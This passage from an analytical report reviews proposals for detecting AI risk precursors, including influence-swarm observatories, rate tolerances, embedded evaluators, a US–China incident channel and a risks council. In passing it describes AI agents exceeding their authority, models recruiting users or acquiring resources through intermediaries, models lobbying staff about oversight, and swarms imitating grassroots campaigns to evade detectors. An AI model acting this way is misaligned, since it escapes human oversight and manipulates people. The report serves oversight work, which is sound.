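This would improve the second answer for AI-run accounts that shift public opinion, and it would let somebody compare evidence across platforms. It might also help with the third answer. The article is mostly about human adversaries, but it also discusses the possibility that swarms will drift from the limits their makers set. A search for coordinated accounts would find such a swarm whether or not anyone was directing it.

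The article gives no budget, and there was no public sign of the observatory by late November 2026. The article is also unclear about who would start the observatory. The main proposal describes a network of independent bodies, but the closing paragraph includes a call for governments to launch it.

The threat may not justify the effort. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the campaign's reliance on human labour limited it in ways that would not apply to AI agents. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect of a large swarm of AI agents on real voters.

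### When watching persuasion becomes watching speech

Who launches the observatory matters a great deal for civil liberties. To find AI persuaders in public debate, someone has to collect what people say about politics and decide that some of it is not genuine. A government could use that power against its critics, and a citizen wrongly labelled as a bot loses their say in the debate. The US closed its influence offices in 2025 partly because of this worry.

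Schroeder and colleagues propose that detectors look at how accounts behave together and ignore whether their claims are true. This avoids the most dangerous judgement, which is deciding what is true. But they concede that genuine grassroots campaigns also arrive in sudden bursts, and that swarms of AI-run accounts could learn to imitate those campaigns.

Even a good detector could accuse many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts belong to a swarm, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts. It flags 900 swarm accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Investigators who receive such a list every week will soon stop reading it carefully. A platform should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look for stronger evidence, such as shared devices, before it removes or labels any account.

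Proof that an account holder is human would reduce the errors but could expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity. The article suggests letting people post anonymously after verifying that they are human. It also warns that politicians who benefit from manipulation may block any of these measures.

The objection is easier to answer for private conversations with a chatbot, because the suspicious part is what the model says. A company can count how often its model raises a political subject unprompted without recording any user's opinions. Because replies often repeat what a user has said, the company would still need privacy safeguards and should give the government only totals. Those totals are useful only if someone has decided in advance what level should cause alarm.

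### Setting a limit on a rate

Banks have a practical way to make that decision. They expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a level they set beforehand. Gomez and colleagues, whose stress test exposed the difficulty of reporting harms that never start or stop, propose the same approach for AI. Their plan has three steps:

1. Developers agree on categories, so that two companies that report the same sign mean the same thing.
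2. Each company measures continuously, where today it publishes occasional studies.
3. Somebody sets a normal rate and the rise above it that requires a report.

Suppose a chatbot company checks a random million conversations each week for cases where its model, unprompted, asks a user to open an account or make a purchase for it. The normal count is 200, mostly errors by the checking software. Chance typically moves such a count by about 14 (the square root of 200). The company sets a limit of 242, which is three times that variation above normal and which chance alone would exceed about once a decade. To catch slower rises, a second rule requires a report after four weeks in a row above 220.

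| Week | Count | Above 242? | Weeks in a row above 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 193 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 215 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 224 | No | 1 |
| 5 | 229 | No | 2 |
| 6 | 227 | No | 3 |
| 7 | 231 | No | 4: report |
| 8 | 262 | Yes: report | 5 |

The second rule gives a warning in week 7, a week before the count passes the main limit. A law requiring every case to be reported would have produced about 200 reports a week from the start, nearly all of them false.

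The method could miss a slow rise if the company kept resetting the normal rate to the average of the previous four weeks. A rate that grew by 1 per cent a week would always look about 2.5 per cent above normal. It would probably never trigger the main limit of 21 per cent above normal, yet after a year it would be 68 per cent higher. A fixed starting point avoids this, but it would not help if the model had been recruiting people since its release, because the starting point would already include the recruitment. The company could compare the new model with older ones, although they might have the same fault.

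Setting tolerances would improve the second answer for private manipulation and recruitment, the worst-covered persuasion precursor. Developers would do the counting, and ideally a regulator would set the limits. Gomez and colleagues do not estimate the cost, and they say that no AI framework yet uses the principle. They note that Anthropic found that severe "disempowerment potential" became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. With an agreed limit, the company would have known whether that rise was large enough to report.

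The method works for frequent, minor events but is nearly useless for rare ones such as the theft of model weights. Developers' data can also miss influence campaigns. Gomez and colleagues point out that pooling every developer's records would not have uncovered the Russian campaigns in their study, which intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors found.

### Evaluators inside the companies

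A developer's counts about its own models are more believable if an outsider can check them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. The testing organisation Apollo Research explains why this access is needed in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's own procedures, such as monitors that do not cover every model.

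This proposal has got further than the others. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consultancy, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors a month later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

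Embedded evaluators could improve the second and third answers because they can check whether a developer searches its logs, and they treat the model itself as a possible source of the threat. They should help most with agents that exceed their authority and with the security of model weights. SecureBio's involvement may extend their work to weapons-relevant help from models. Neither company has announced an evaluation of whether its models lobby staff about oversight, though embedded evaluators would be well placed to run one. It should cover the evaluators' own conversations with models, since the evaluators will also hold key posts.

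The main objection is that the companies still control the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies have considerable say over what outsiders see, which risks outsiders study and what they publish. Another concern is Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly and has run a joint business with it since December 2025. An open letter from evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has significant other business with the same company. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, which would use their own funds. None of this shows what a full programme would cost.

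How freely staff can talk to evaluators is already in dispute. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

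Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which a developer would make specific safety claims and evaluators would try to confirm or disprove each one and publish the result. A claim that monitoring covers every internal agent, for example, is much easier to check than a general promise to be careful. Evaluators should also list what they could not examine, so that readers do not mistake restricted access for a clean result.

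### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Embedded evaluators cannot help when rival governments need to share evidence. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel would improve the fourth answer by letting one government tell the other about an agent that had entered its networks. It should cost little, since it mainly needs a few officials and a secure line.

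The channel could be particularly useful when an AI causes the incident. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might well take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt message could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to notify each other of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation.

The other government might not believe such a message, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say "our AI did it by itself". Technical evidence would make the claim more credible, but could reveal what the model can do. The other side must also be willing to talk. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. An auditor should find out which offices run the AI channel, what they count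 as an incident and whether either side has used it.

### Somebody to put the signs together

The schemes described so far do little to address the fifth question, whether anyone compares evidence from different routes. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, addresses it directly in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). She wants the US government to convene an AI risks council every week, with technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of that week's signs and what to do if it were true. One White House official would receive its classified assessment and be responsible for acting on it. Earlier, in July, Hersman argued for an AI "threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026).

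Easterly says the council would need no new agency or law, and she points to a CISA programme in which rival companies shared sensitive threat information. It would therefore be easy to set up. But her list of members leaves out banks, synthesis companies and social media platforms, so the council would see mostly cyber evidence unless it invited them. A group that looks for the worst explanation every week could also raise so many false alarms that officials stop listening. Her plan reduces this risk by requiring evidence against each scenario as well as for it.

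Trump's task force has some of the right people, but no weekly assessment of this kind is public. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

### What the proposals would cover

| Proposal | Answers it would mainly improve | Cyber-led | Weapons-led | Persuasion-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
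| US information-sharing centre | Passing findings on | Yes, for members | None planned | Phishing at most |
| Federated monitoring body | Searching; AI as suspect | Yes, where agents leave public traces | Very little | Only what users notice and post |
| AI Influence Observatory | Searching; comparing platforms | No | No | Yes, for public accounts |
| Tolerances | Searching | Frequent minor breaches | Possibly, for risky answers | Yes, for private conversations |
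| Embedded evaluators | Searching; AI as suspect | Yes, for developers' own agents and weights | Possibly, for help from models | Possible, but none announced |
| US–China channel | Passing findings on | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Unlikely |
| Weekly risks council | Comparing routes | Yes | Only if it invites the data holders | Only if it invites the data holders |

None of these proposals would collect evidence on two of the nine precursors, suspicious DNA or RNA orders and purchases through an intermediary. The new US screening policy separately addresses the orders, at least for the suppliers it covers, but there is no such remedy for purchases through an intermediary. Bollinger and colleagues recognise that financial records would help to expose an AI acquiring resources, but a body that relied on public evidence could not see bank records or laboratory invoices.

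As a modest start, contract laboratories could ask new clients who decides what they order, and financial intelligence units could add suspected AI control to the categories in their reporting forms. A freelancer who knew he was fronting for an AI could lie, but one who had never met his employer and had wondered about it might say enough for the laboratory to make a report.
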